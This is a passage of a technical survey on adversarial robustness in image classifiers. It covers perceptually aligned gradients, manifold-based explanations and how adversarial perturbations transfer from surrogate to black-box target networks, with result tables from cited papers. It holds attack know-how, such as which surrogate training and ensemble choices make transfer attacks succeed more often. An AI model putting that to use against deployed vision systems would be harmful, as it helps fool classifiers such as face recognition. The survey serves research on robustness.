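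Adversarial training isn't the only way to get such gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them under randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and averages the results:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + noise) ]

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Averaging over it allows a proof, with high confidence, that no perturbation within a certain ℓ2 distance changes the label, so masking can't explain the robustness. Kaur and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy pictures, with no adversarial examples, and smoothed it with σ = 0.5. When they attacked the smoothed network with a large perturbation budget, recognisable features of the target class appeared in the pictures.

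With noise at σ = 1, the attack tended to produce one coherent object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object over the picture. This comparison relied on looking at examples and did not measure numerically how recognisable they were. More noise also makes a smoothed network more robust and less accurate.

### Robustness off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposed a measure of this alignment and an explanation for it. Natural pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often model this part as a curved surface called the data manifold. A move along the surface changes one plausible picture into another, for example by turning a cat's head. A move at right angles to the surface adds something that doesn't occur in ordinary photographs, such as a faint artificial pattern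 over the cat.

Suppose a classifier scores pictures as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ varies between pictures and x₂ is always zero. The training data contains no information about w₂, so ordinary training leaves it at its random starting value. If the weights are 1 and 3, the input gradient is (1, 3), which points mostly off the manifold.

When both features receive small random noise of equal strength, the second feature causes 9/10 of the average squared change in the score. The off-manifold part of the gradient also makes up 9/10 of its squared length. Srinivas and colleagues prove that these two fractions are equal for small noise in any number of dimensions. Noise u changes the score by about g · u, and the average square of this change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient g. The same is true of the off-manifold parts of u and g. A network that is much less sensitive to noise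 off the manifold than along it therefore has a gradient that lies almost entirely along the manifold.

Robust training can produce this state even though it treats all directions alike. One such method penalizes the gradient's squared length, which is w₁² + w₂² in the example. Shrinking either weight lowers the penalty, but only shrinking w₁ makes the labels harder to fit. As a result, w₂ falls to zero and only the useful direction remains.

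Movements along the manifold also include changes that are irrelevant to the label, such as a different background. The gradient of the Bayes classifier leaves these out. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)

where p(x | y) is the density of pictures in class y and p(x) is the density of all pictures. The first term on the right is the density gradient of the class, the direction in which the picture becomes more typical of that class. If the background is unrelated to the class, it contributes equally to both terms and cancels. For two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same noise in every feature, the result is a multiple of μ, the direction from one class to the other.

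### Why the match peaks at moderate robustness

Nobody can compute the Bayes classifier's gradient for photographs, so Srinivas and colleagues used the density gradient of the class as a stand-in and estimated it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They compared this estimate with the input gradients of CIFAR-10 networks using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and rebuilds them. They trained ResNet-18s with several robust training methods, including adversarial training, each at many strengths, and found the same pattern each time.

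| Robust training | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Clean accuracy | Match with the density gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Higher than along it | Moderate | High | Poor |
| Moderate | Lower than along it | Almost unchanged | High | Best |
| Excessive | Very low | Falling | Falling steeply | Getting worse |

At first, robust training can remove sensitivity to changes that real pictures never contain, which lowers accuracy only slightly. Once most of that sensitivity is gone, the network can become more robust only by responding less to changes that do occur, including differences between classes. Accuracy then falls, and the gradient loses some of the features that matched the data. Similarly, in Kumano's formula for the best robust weights, μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ), the weights move away from those of the Bayes classifier, μᵢ / λᵢ, as τ grows.

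Srinivas and colleagues conclude that training shouldn't aim for more robustness than the Bayes classifier has. Benchmarks can't identify that level because they don't distinguish between the two kinds of sensitivity.

The theory has gaps. The proofs cover the Bayes classifier and the link between sensitivity and gradients, but they don't show that robust training makes a deep network insensitive to changes off the manifold. The density gradient also includes the background, which the Bayes classifier's gradient would leave out. Another test added a letter "A" to handwritten digits as an irrelevant object. The robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, as the theory predicts. The standard network showed the same difference, but more weakly.

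Non-robust features are harder to fit into this account. They distinguish real classes but look like noise to people, so a gradient can reflect the data without being recognisable to them. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* uses "off-manifold" for directions in which pictures vary only slightly. It argues that these directions contain features a robust classifier needs when the classes overlap in the main directions. Gradient descent learns such features slowly, so it argues that adversarial vulnerability comes partly from incomplete training. If that is right, removing all sensitivity in these directions would be a mistake.

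Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, explain recognisable gradients without a manifold. Near a picture x, approximate the gap between the correct score and a rival score by w · x + b, where w is the gradient of the gap. The distance to the decision boundary is then

(w · x + b) / ‖w‖

If b is at most m times the length of w, this distance can't exceed ‖x‖ + m, and it reaches that limit only when w points in the same direction as x. The most robust gradient is therefore a scaled copy of the picture.

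This result applies to the linear approximation, which can't hold over such distances in a deep network, since a perturbation of length ‖x‖ is enough to turn the whole picture black. The prediction also differs from that of Srinivas and colleagues, whose ideal gradient shows the difference between classes. Both kinds of gradient would look recognisable, so we can't distinguish the two theories by looking at gradients.

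### Constant pixels as a test

In the two-feature example, the fragile direction is a feature that never changes in training. Bai, Wang and colleagues (February 2026) deliberately added such features to CIFAR-10 pictures in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*. They spread the pixels of each picture over a larger grid and filled the gaps with a constant value. With a spacing of five, a 32×32 picture grows to 160×160, and 24 of every 25 pixels are filler. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pictures using standard training, then attacked it with a budget of 8/255, which applied to the filler as well.

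| Test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 90.47% | 0.01% |
| Pictures with filler | 95.63% | 0.00% |
| Pictures with filler, reset to its constant value after the attack | 95.63% | 86.25% |

Resetting the filler pixels undid most of the damage, so the attack had worked mainly through pixels that contain no information about the picture. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network became more accurate by making its loss steep in the filler directions, and that this explains the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

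The steep directions are real, but the rest of the conclusion doesn't follow. The network trained on the original pictures already had almost no robustness, so the experiment can't show that higher accuracy reduced it. The gain in accuracy may also have a simpler cause. A standard ResNet-18 usually reaches 93% or 94% on CIFAR-10, but the first layer of this one samples only every second pixel in each direction, which discards much of the detail in a 32×32 picture. Enlarging the picture could make up for that loss.

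The 86.25% isn't a measure of robustness either, because the attack didn't take the reset into account. An attacker who knew about the reset would follow the gradient of the original pixels alone. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and present the reset as a diagnostic tool, not as a secure defence. Their other results show that the original pixels can be just as fragile as the filler. With a spacing of two, clean accuracy was 95.13%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% even after the reset. The experiment therefore demonstrates well that ordinary training leaves unused directions steep, but it is weak evidence about why accurate networks are fragile.

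### Training for recognisable gradients

If robust training makes gradients recognisable, training for recognisable gradients might make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a term to the ordinary loss:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · (sum over all labels k of 1 − cos(∇ₓ f_k(x), t_k(x)))

Here f_k is the network's score for label k, and t_k is a target direction that should make the picture look more like class k. The added term depends only on the direction of the gradient. Training used no perturbed pictures.

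The simplest target they tried points from the image towards an arbitrary training image of class k, and another points towards the average image of that class. For the most principled target, they used a diffusion model to estimate both density gradients in Bayes' rule and subtracted one from the other. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2, 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞, 8/255 |
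|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target: one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

All the targets gave substantial robustness, and the diffusion model's gave the most. A larger λ made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, twice the usual size, the diffusion targets gave 30.43% robust accuracy, compared with 18.81% for ℓ2 adversarial training. But they lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, more than either kind of adversarial training did.

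The method did better where adversarial training performs poorly. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, it reached 74.79% clean accuracy and 43.53% robust accuracy at 4/255, while ℓ∞ adversarial training reached 54.90% and 28.30%. Adding the new term to TRADES raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 from 43.54% to 45.78%, but that baseline is weak. RobustBench lists the original TRADES network, which has the same architecture, at 53.08%.

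Masking is a concern because the method trains the gradients that most attacks use. It is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because AutoAttack includes an attack without gradients, the network contains no randomness or rounding, and robust accuracy fell, as it should, from 23.97% to 1.92% when the ℓ∞ budget doubled. An attack adapted to the method would be stronger evidence than AutoAttack alone.

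Smoothness could also explain the gain. The target that points towards the class average is that average minus the image, so a small change in the image changes the target only slightly. A network that matches such targets must have gradient directions that change slowly, and low curvature gives robustness whether or not people can recognise anything in the gradient. A useful control would replace each class average with a fixed noise image, which would make the targets meaningless but just as smooth.

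Recognisable gradients don't guarantee robustness. The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence had them, and its developers offered them as evidence that it was robust, but its accuracy fell to about 11% under an attack adapted to it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients but little robustness.

The link from robustness to recognisable gradient structure is better supported than the reverse. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that use a trained network to reconstruct what its private training images looked like. More robust networks generally produced gradients with more recognisable structure under these attacks, so robustness to small perturbations can make training data easier to reconstruct.

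## When a surrogate's gradient points the right way for another model

An attacker without access to the target's parameters has to follow a surrogate's gradient instead. This works if the two models' gradients point in similar directions, both at the original image and as the perturbation grows.

### The first-order rule

Write g_s for the surrogate's input gradient at a picture and g_t for the target's. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best single step for fooling the surrogate is its own gradient, scaled to length ε:

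δ = ε · g_s / ‖g_s‖

For a small perturbation, the target's loss rises by about g_t · δ. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos(g_s, g_t)

An attacker using the target's own gradient, g_t, would have a cosine of 1 and raise the target's loss by ε‖g_t‖. The cosine, or gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of this white-box gain that a surrogate achieves. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this rule and its counterparts for other norms.

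For an image with 3,072 values, a budget of 0.5 and a target gradient of length 2, the white-box step raises the loss by about 1. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.2 to the target's is 78 degrees away from it, but a step along it still raises the loss by about 0.2. A random step typically changes the loss by only about 0.018, because the squared cosines between any vector and 3,072 perpendicular axes add up to 1, which makes a typical cosine 1/√3,072.

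Under an ℓ∞ budget, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. If those signs are right for pixel values that make up 60% of the target gradient's total absolute size and wrong for the other 40%, the attack achieves 60% − 40% = 20% of the white-box gain.

A surrogate attack can succeed with only a fifth of a white-box attack's gain. If the target is linear and has two labels, a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's fools it on exactly the pictures where a white-box attack would succeed with a fifth of the budget. Standard networks are often that fragile. In Hou and Liu's tests, a budget of 1/255, less than a fifth of the usual 8/255, lowered the standard network's accuracy by 37 points. It lowered the accuracy of the network trained at 8/255 by only 4 points, so the same surrogate would do little harm to that network.

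The rule also explains why transfer can be asymmetric. The cosine stays the same when the surrogate and target swap roles, but the rise in loss depends on the length of the target's gradient, and the two models' gradients may have very different lengths.

### What curvature adds

The rule assumes that neither gradient changes as the perturbation grows. If the target's loss is curved, the second-order term of the Taylor expansion raises or lowers the estimated increase in loss.

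Curvature in the surrogate's loss affects the perturbation that PGD produces. If the surrogate's gradient changes direction quickly, PGD's later steps follow bends in the surrogate's loss that the target's loss may not have.

For example, suppose that the surrogate's gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with the target's. A move of 0.25 in the direction of greatest curvature changes the gradient by 0.25 times the curvature. With a curvature of 10, the change has length 2.5, and if it is perpendicular to both gradients, the cosine falls to

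0.2 / √(1 + 2.5²) ≈ 0.07

With a curvature of 0.4, the cosine stays at 0.199. Alignment at the original image therefore helps a many-step attack little if the surrogate has high curvature.

### Simple surrogates and fragile targets

Demontis and colleagues tested their rule on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained linear classifiers, support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests, each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version. (Regularisation limits how closely a classifier can fit its training data.) They trained the surrogates on 5,900 digits and the targets on a separate 5,900.

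Strongly regularised targets had smaller input gradients and were harder to fool, as the factor ‖g_t‖ predicts. This comparison works only between classifiers of the same type. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable. A classifier with a steep loss can still be hard to fool if the loss has to rise a long way before the label changes.

Gradient alignment also predicted transfer. When two classifiers' gradients had a higher cosine similarity, attacks on them produced more similar perturbations, and attacks crafted on the surrogate caused a larger share of the errors that a white-box attack on the target would cause.

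Strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average, even when they learned from only a fifth of the digits. Demontis and colleagues explain this by how much the surrogate's loss ℓ at a given point varies between training sets:

V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

Here E is the average over surrogates trained on different samples of the same data. If V is large, a peak in one surrogate's loss may be due to its particular training sample, and there is then no reason to expect a perturbation toward that peak to fool another classifier.

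Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no useful gradient, yet small perturbations computed on most of the other classifiers fooled them. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel value was above 0.002, and the attack raised that value from 0 to 0.028. In a second experiment, on Android apps, the attack could change only a few features at a time, and the forests were much more robust. The other results were similar to those on digits.

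These experiments suggest that attacks transfer better from smoother surrogates. This is only partly true for deep networks, because strong adversarial training produces very smooth networks whose attacks transfer poorly.

### A lower bound on transfer

In 2021 Jacob Springer, Melanie Mitchell and Garrett Kenyon reported that attacks transfer better from a surrogate trained adversarially with a small perturbation budget than from an ordinary one, but that a large budget removes the benefit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to explain this pattern in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023). They modified a lower bound on transfer, which Zhuolin Yang and colleagues had proved in 2021, to use the curvature of the loss at real images.

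The bound counts a transfer as successful if both networks label the original picture correctly and both mislabel the perturbed one. According to the proof, the probability of this is at least

1 − α − e_s − e_t − [ε(1 + α) − (1 − α)(c_s − ε√(2 − 2S))] / (ε − c_t)

The symbols have these meanings:

- α is the highest probability that the perturbation fails to fool the surrogate.
- e_s and e_t are the clean errors of the surrogate and the target.
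- S is the lowest cosine between the two networks' gradients on any picture.
- c_s is a distance along the surrogate's gradient. A perturbation that moves less than this can't fool the surrogate on any picture.
- c_t is a distance along the target's gradient. A perturbation that moves at least this far always fools the target.

For a single picture, the distance behind c_s is

(lowest loss of any wrong label at x + δ − L_s(x) − ½σ_s ε²) / ‖g_s‖

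where L_s(x) is the surrogate's loss for the correct label on the original picture and σ_s is its largest curvature on any picture. The value of c_s is the smallest such distance.

A perturbation of length at most ε that fools the surrogate must move the input at least c_s along the surrogate's gradient. When scaled to length 1, the surrogate's and target's gradients are √(2 − 2S) apart, where S is the cosine similarity between them. The perturbation must therefore also move the input at least c_s − ε√(2 − 2S) along the target's gradient. The larger this distance, the more likely the target is to make a mistake.

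The bound depends on all three properties of the surrogate. Its clean error counts directly against transfer. Better alignment makes the square root smaller. Smoothness raises c_s, because a sharply curved loss can rise a lot without much movement along the gradient, and we then learn little about a perturbation's direction from the fact that it fooled the surrogate.

The bound gives the direction of these effects, but it is too weak to predict success rates. In a very favourable case, where α, e_s, e_t and c_t are all zero and c_s equals ε, the bound is 1 − √(2 − 2S). It then guarantees transfer on 55% of pictures at a cosine of 0.9, but guarantees nothing at 0.5 or below. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of only 0.141 on CIFAR-10 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16, another common design. Attacks between such networks succeed far more often than the bound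 guarantees.

### The rise and fall with the training budget

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 adversarial budgets from 0.01 to 1, and fine-tuned ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with budgets from 0.05 to 5. They attacked each surrogate with PGD and tested the perturbations on networks with other architectures. On both datasets, as the training budget increased, the success rate on those networks rose and then fell.

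One test used ImageNette surrogates and a classifier that the researchers had not trained. The table shows the share of perturbed images that fooled that classifier.

| Surrogate | Attack budget 8/255 | Attack budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6% | 52.2% |
| Adversarially trained, budget 1 | 35.0% | 82.6% |
| Adversarially trained, budget 5 | 15.6% | 60.0% |

Adversarial training smooths a surrogate's loss because it penalises curvature, and most of this smoothing happens at small perturbation budgets. The alignment of its gradients with those of ordinary target models falls more gradually as the budget grows. Zhang and colleagues infer that the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment at small budgets. At larger budgets, the surrogate gets hardly any smoother, but its alignment keeps getting worse.

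If this is right, smoothness should matter more for larger attacks, which move further from the original picture. The table fits this, since the surrogate trained with budget 5 beats the ordinary one only at 16/255. The CIFAR-10 results also fit. Against a ResNet-50 target, the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.54 at an attack budget of 4/255 to 0.75 at 16/255, while the correlation between alignment and success fell from 0.91 to 0.76. A linear formula using both properties accounted for 88% to 91% of the variation in success.

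These correlations are across training methods that also differ in other ways, so they don't prove that the two properties cause transfer. Another weakness is that smoothness is measured by the average largest curvature of the loss. Halving the loss halves this measure but doesn't change the steps PGD takes, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. The relevant quantity for an attack is the curvature relative to the length of the gradient, as in the formula for c_s.

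### Success rates for different surrogates

The same study compared adversarial training with other ways of training a surrogate. Two of them aim at smoothness, one directly and one indirectly. The first adds the length of the input gradient to the loss. The second, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for parameters θ whose neighbours also have a low loss:

minimise over θ: max over ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ′)

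In practice, each update first moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original parameters.

The other four methods are common forms of data augmentation:

- Mixup blends two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes the labels.
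- Cutout hides a random part of the picture.
- Label smoothing moves some of the probability from the correct label to the other labels.

The next table shows CIFAR-10 results at an attack budget of 8/255. All the surrogates are ResNet-18s, and the last three columns give success rates against ordinary networks. "Strong" means the heaviest setting tested, such as a 90% chance of blending for Mixup.

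| Surrogate's training | Surrogate's clean accuracy | ResNet-50 target | VGG-16 target | DenseNet-121 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.40% | 79.9% | 71.4% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial | 94.30% | 87.8% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 92.76% | 96.0% | 93.2% | 96.9% |
| Sharpness-aware | 95.20% | 97.5% | 94.1% | 99.6% |
| Strong Cutout | 95.79% | 63.9% | 53.1% | 80.4% |
| Strong label smoothing | 94.35% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 63.4% |
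| Strong Mixup | 96.13% | 31.3% | 27.6% | 40.7% |
| Strong CutMix | 95.93% | 19.5% | 15.7% | 22.6% |

The adversarially trained surrogate lost 0.1 points of clean accuracy, so it must be only slightly robust. It doesn't represent the robust classifiers on public leaderboards. Larger comparisons from 2025 and 2026 cover those classifiers.

Even this small amount of robustness didn't always help. Against DenseNet-121 at 4/255, attacks from the adversarially trained surrogate succeeded on 65.3% of pictures, and attacks from the ordinary one succeeded on 70.7%. At 8/255 the difference was 0.8 points, which is within the variation between training runs. A smaller attack depends more on alignment and less on smoothness, which may be why the ordinary surrogate did better at 4/255.

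Sharpness-aware training did well on CIFAR-10 partly because it improved alignment. Its gradients had an average cosine of 0.196 with those of an ordinary VGG-16, compared with 0.141 for ordinary training and 0.139 for the input-gradient penalty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network trained this way behaves like an average of many networks, but they call this speculative.

The order changed on ImageNette. Against DenseNet-121 at 8/255, the input-gradient penalty reached 85.6% and sharpness-aware training 72.8%. The smoother surrogate therefore did better on one dataset and the better-aligned one on the other. Combining sharpness-aware training with a similar penalty on the input gradients of the scores gave the best result in both settings, with 98.6% against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and 93.6% against the ImageNette DenseNet-121.

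### Why alignment might fall

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of alignment to a change in the training data. Adversarial training replaces ordinary images with perturbed ones, many of which lie off the manifold of natural images. A larger perturbation budget moves the surrogate's training data further from an ordinary target's, so the two networks learn different functions and their gradients at ordinary images differ.

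They tested this idea with the four augmentations, which also change the training data. All four lowered the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and that of an ordinary VGG-16 target, from 0.141 to 0.103 with Cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing, 0.036 with CutMix and 0.035 with Mixup. Cutout changes only the picture, while the other three change the label, so changing the labels seems to lower the cosine more.

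The explanation also predicts that networks trained on similarly altered data will agree with each other. Two Mixup networks had a cosine of 0.160, compared with only 0.038 for an ordinary surrogate and a Mixup target. Training the surrogate in the same way as the target also helped against adversarially trained networks. Against a VGG-16 trained with a budget of 0.05, attacks from an ordinary surrogate succeeded on 22.5% of pictures, and attacks from a surrogate trained like the target succeeded on 69.6%.

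But better alignment didn't always bring better transfer. Attacks on the Mixup target succeeded on 69.3% of pictures with the ordinary surrogate and 54.4% with the Mixup surrogate, even though the ordinary surrogate's gradient had a much lower cosine similarity to the target's. If both measurements used the same networks, alignment at the original picture can't explain this result. Smoothness might, since Mixup made most CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth.

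The augmentation experiments are only indirect evidence about adversarial training. They show that changing the training data can reduce alignment, but not that off-manifold images are why robust networks lose alignment. The feature account of Ilyas and colleagues predicts the same decline, because a robust network ignores non-robust features that an ordinary target still uses, so its gradient lacks part of the target's gradient.

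The work of Srinivas and colleagues suggests that a little robust training could even improve alignment. In their two-feature example, ordinary training leaves a weight of 1 on the useful feature and a random weight of size 3 on a feature that never varies. If two networks share the useful weight but have unrelated random weights, the cosine between their gradients averages 1/10. Removing the random weight from the surrogate raises this to 1/√10, about 0.32. The measured results are mixed. The surrogate with light adversarial training had a cosine of 0.139 with the ordinary VGG-16, no better than with ordinary training, but the penalty on the input gradients of the scores raised the cosine to 0.185.

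### Accuracy and generalisation

Transfer resembles generalisation, since a perturbation has to work on a network the attack didn't use, just as a classifier has to work on images outside its training set. One might therefore expect the surrogates that generalise best to produce the perturbations that transfer best.

A surrogate needs to be accurate. There is no reason to expect a network that hasn't learned to tell cats from dogs to share the gradient of one that has, and the lower bound subtracts the surrogate's clean error. Once a surrogate is accurate, a few more points of accuracy don't necessarily help. All the networks in the CIFAR-10 table classified at least 99.99% of their training pictures correctly, so their test accuracy also measures how well they generalise. The surrogates trained with strong Mixup and strong CutMix had the highest test accuracy but the lowest attack success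 rates.

Across the study's surrogates, the correlation between accuracy and success against ResNet-50 was 0.12 at 4/255, −0.05 at 8/255 and −0.26 at 16/255. The surrogates in the table differ in accuracy by less than four points, so these correlations don't show that accuracy is unimportant. A comparison that included poor classifiers would probably show a much stronger effect.

A more accurate vision transformer can also be a worse surrogate. An ordinary ViT-B/16 with 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet was a worse surrogate against all six targets tested than a sharpness-aware version with 80.2%. The two networks differ in other ways too, since the ordinary one was pretrained on a larger dataset and trained with strong augmentation, including Mixup.

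Yilin Wang and Farzan Farnia reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. They used spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of a network can stretch the difference between two inputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, both generalisation and transfer improved, and Wang and Farnia took this as evidence that the two are connected.

Zhang and colleagues reply that spectral normalisation also makes the surrogate smoother, because it limits how much each layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. Three layers that can each double a difference can together multiply it by up to eight, but if no layer can enlarge it, the whole network can't either. Limiting the layers therefore also limits the input gradient, and the greater smoothness could explain the better transfer even if generalisation plays no part.

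Because spectral normalisation changes both properties at once, that experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The augmentations improved generalisation but transfer got worse, so better generalisation alone is evidently not enough to make a good surrogate.

### Several surrogates and unknown targets

Using several surrogates can improve alignment, because averaging cancels the parts of each gradient that the others don't share. Suppose that N surrogates have gradients of length 1, and that every pair of networks, including the target, has cosine c. The cosine between the surrogates' average gradient and the target's gradient is then

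c / √((1 + (N − 1)c) / N)

With c = 0.141, using ten surrogates raises the cosine from 0.14 to 0.30, and adding more brings it closer to a limit of √c, or 0.38. Copies of the same surrogate would not raise it, because their gradients are identical and have no differences to cancel out.

This calculation assumes that the target resembles the surrogates as much as they resemble one another, which an attacker can't check. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory that doesn't need this assumption. It treats the surrogates and the targets as random draws from two populations of networks. For a perturbed picture x′, R_S(x′) measures how badly the attack fails on average over the surrogate population, and R_T(x′) does the same for the target population. Lower values are better for the attacker.

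Their bound has this form:

R_T(x′) ≤ average failure on the available surrogates + sharpness + D/a + b·r + sampling error

The sharpness term is the most that the average failure on those surrogates can increase when the perturbed picture x′ moves a small distance ρ in any direction. It is small if x′ lies in a flat region, where nearby pictures fool the surrogates almost as well. The term measures smoothness at x′ rather than at the original picture, where Zhang and colleagues measure it.

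D describes how differently the two populations respond to perturbed pictures, counting only pictures whose average failure on the surrogate population is at most r. The constants a and b depend on how the theory measures this difference. In the simplest version, a is 1, b is 0, and D is the largest difference between R_T and R_S on any such picture. If the failure on the surrogates is 0.05, the sharpness is 0.10 and D is 0.30, the average failure on the targets is at most 0.45 plus the sampling error.

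This simplest version is true almost by definition, since the difference for one picture can't exceed the largest difference for any picture. An attacker also can't calculate D without access to the targets. The sampling error weakens the bound further. For a CIFAR-10 picture and ten surrogates, the error term is about 8 if ρ equals the perturbation budget, although failure in this version ranges only from 0 to 1. Reducing the term below 1 would take more than 500 surrogates.

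The theory is therefore more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. It shows why success on the surrogates isn't enough, and why flatness and a varied set of surrogates might both help. Zheng and colleagues designed an attack that uses both ideas. They report that it outperformed 23 earlier methods and that each idea contributed to the gain.

### Whether a particular example will transfer

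Success rates are averages over many pictures, so they are a poor guide to any one of them. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, asked whether an attacker could know in advance that a particular example would fool a particular target. A spy, or someone trying to get past a face-recognition system, might abandon an attack with a 20% chance of failing.

In one experiment, the attacker knew a great deal about the targets. The VGG-19 surrogate and the 100 targets had the same design and the same CIFAR-10 training pictures, and differed only in their random starting parameters. Across 100 perturbations of each of 100 test pictures, a perturbation fooled 36% of the targets on average. In a similar experiment on MNIST, the average was 8%.

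Changing only the surrogate's starting parameters also changed the results. Katzir and Elovici built matching perturbations on two surrogates and compared their effects on the targets. The outcomes agreed in 80% of cases, but this figure includes many perturbations that fooled no target. Without them, agreement was 27%.

Success against one type of classifier also did not predict success against another. The perturbations that fooled 8% of the MNIST networks fooled 74% of random forests, and the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.24. The high rate for forests fits the earlier finding that tiny changes in pixel values can push a digit across a tree's threshold.

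These success rates aren't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, because Katzir and Elovici used perturbed inputs that lie very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, while PGD keeps raising the loss within the full budget. A perturbation that barely fools the surrogate may fail on a target whose boundary is only slightly further away. Attacks that push further past the boundary might transfer more predictably.

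Their own figures also suggest that transfer is partly predictable. On CIFAR-10, the share of targets fooled had a standard deviation of 0.45 over all perturbations, but only 0.19 on average among perturbations of the same picture, so much of the variation comes from the choice of picture. We would expect this from the first-order rule, since some pictures lie closer to the targets' boundaries than others.

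The overall standard deviation of 0.45 is surprisingly high. A share that averages 0.36 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.48, which occurs when every perturbation fools either all the targets or none. If the reported numbers are right, most perturbations must have fooled nearly all the targets or almost none, and an attacker could have learned a lot by testing them on a few similar networks. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that perfect transfer was extremely rare.

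Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer threatens real systems much less than people had thought. Their evidence supports this when an attacker needs one particular example to work on the first try against an unfamiliar type of classifier. It is much less reassuring when the attacker can tolerate failing on most pictures.

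## Standard and robust surrogates compared

Slightly robust surrogates have the largest advantage in targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as "goldfish" for a picture of a dog, and any other label counts as a failure. Targeted attacks usually transfer much less often than attacks that accept any mistake.

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) measured how targeted transfer changes with the surrogate's robustness. They used ten ResNet-50s as surrogates, one standard and nine adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, and assigned each a different wrong label. The attack took 300 gradient steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. At every step it randomly resized, cropped and flipped the image so that the perturbation wouldn't depend on exact pixel positions.

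The table shows how often the target returned the chosen label. The first row is an average over eight convolutional networks, the older family that includes ResNet and VGG. ViT is a transformer, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

| Target | Standard surrogate | Surrogate trained with budget 0.1 | Surrogate trained with budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight convolutional networks | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
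| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A training budget of 0.1 is tiny compared with the changes the attack can make, which have an ℓ2 length of up to about 24. Attack success against the convolutional networks peaked near a budget of 0.1 and kept falling as the budget rose past 1. Somewhat more robust surrogates worked best against the transformers.

The best training budget also depends on the attack. The results above come from an attack that directly raises the score of the chosen label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, average success against the convolutional networks was 12.8% for the standard surrogate, and 53.5% and 61.2% for the surrogates trained with budgets 0.1 and 1. Raising the score directly instead of using cross-entropy helped the standard surrogate most, so a better attack can partly compensate for using a standard surrogate.

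### Features that several networks share

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed an explanation. If many non-robust features are small details of recognisable objects, different standard networks may rely on different details. A robust network has to use larger patterns, such as the shape of a whole dog, and these contain many of the small details. A perturbation that imitates the larger pattern can therefore affect several standard networks at once.

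They tested this on CIFAR-10 by rebuilding test pictures from one ResNet-50's activations, much as Ilyas and colleagues had built their training pictures. A separately trained standard ResNet-50 then labelled the rebuilt pictures. Its label matched the original picture's 58.3% of the time when the first network was standard, 79.9% when the first network had a training budget of 1/16, and 56.3% when that budget was 1.

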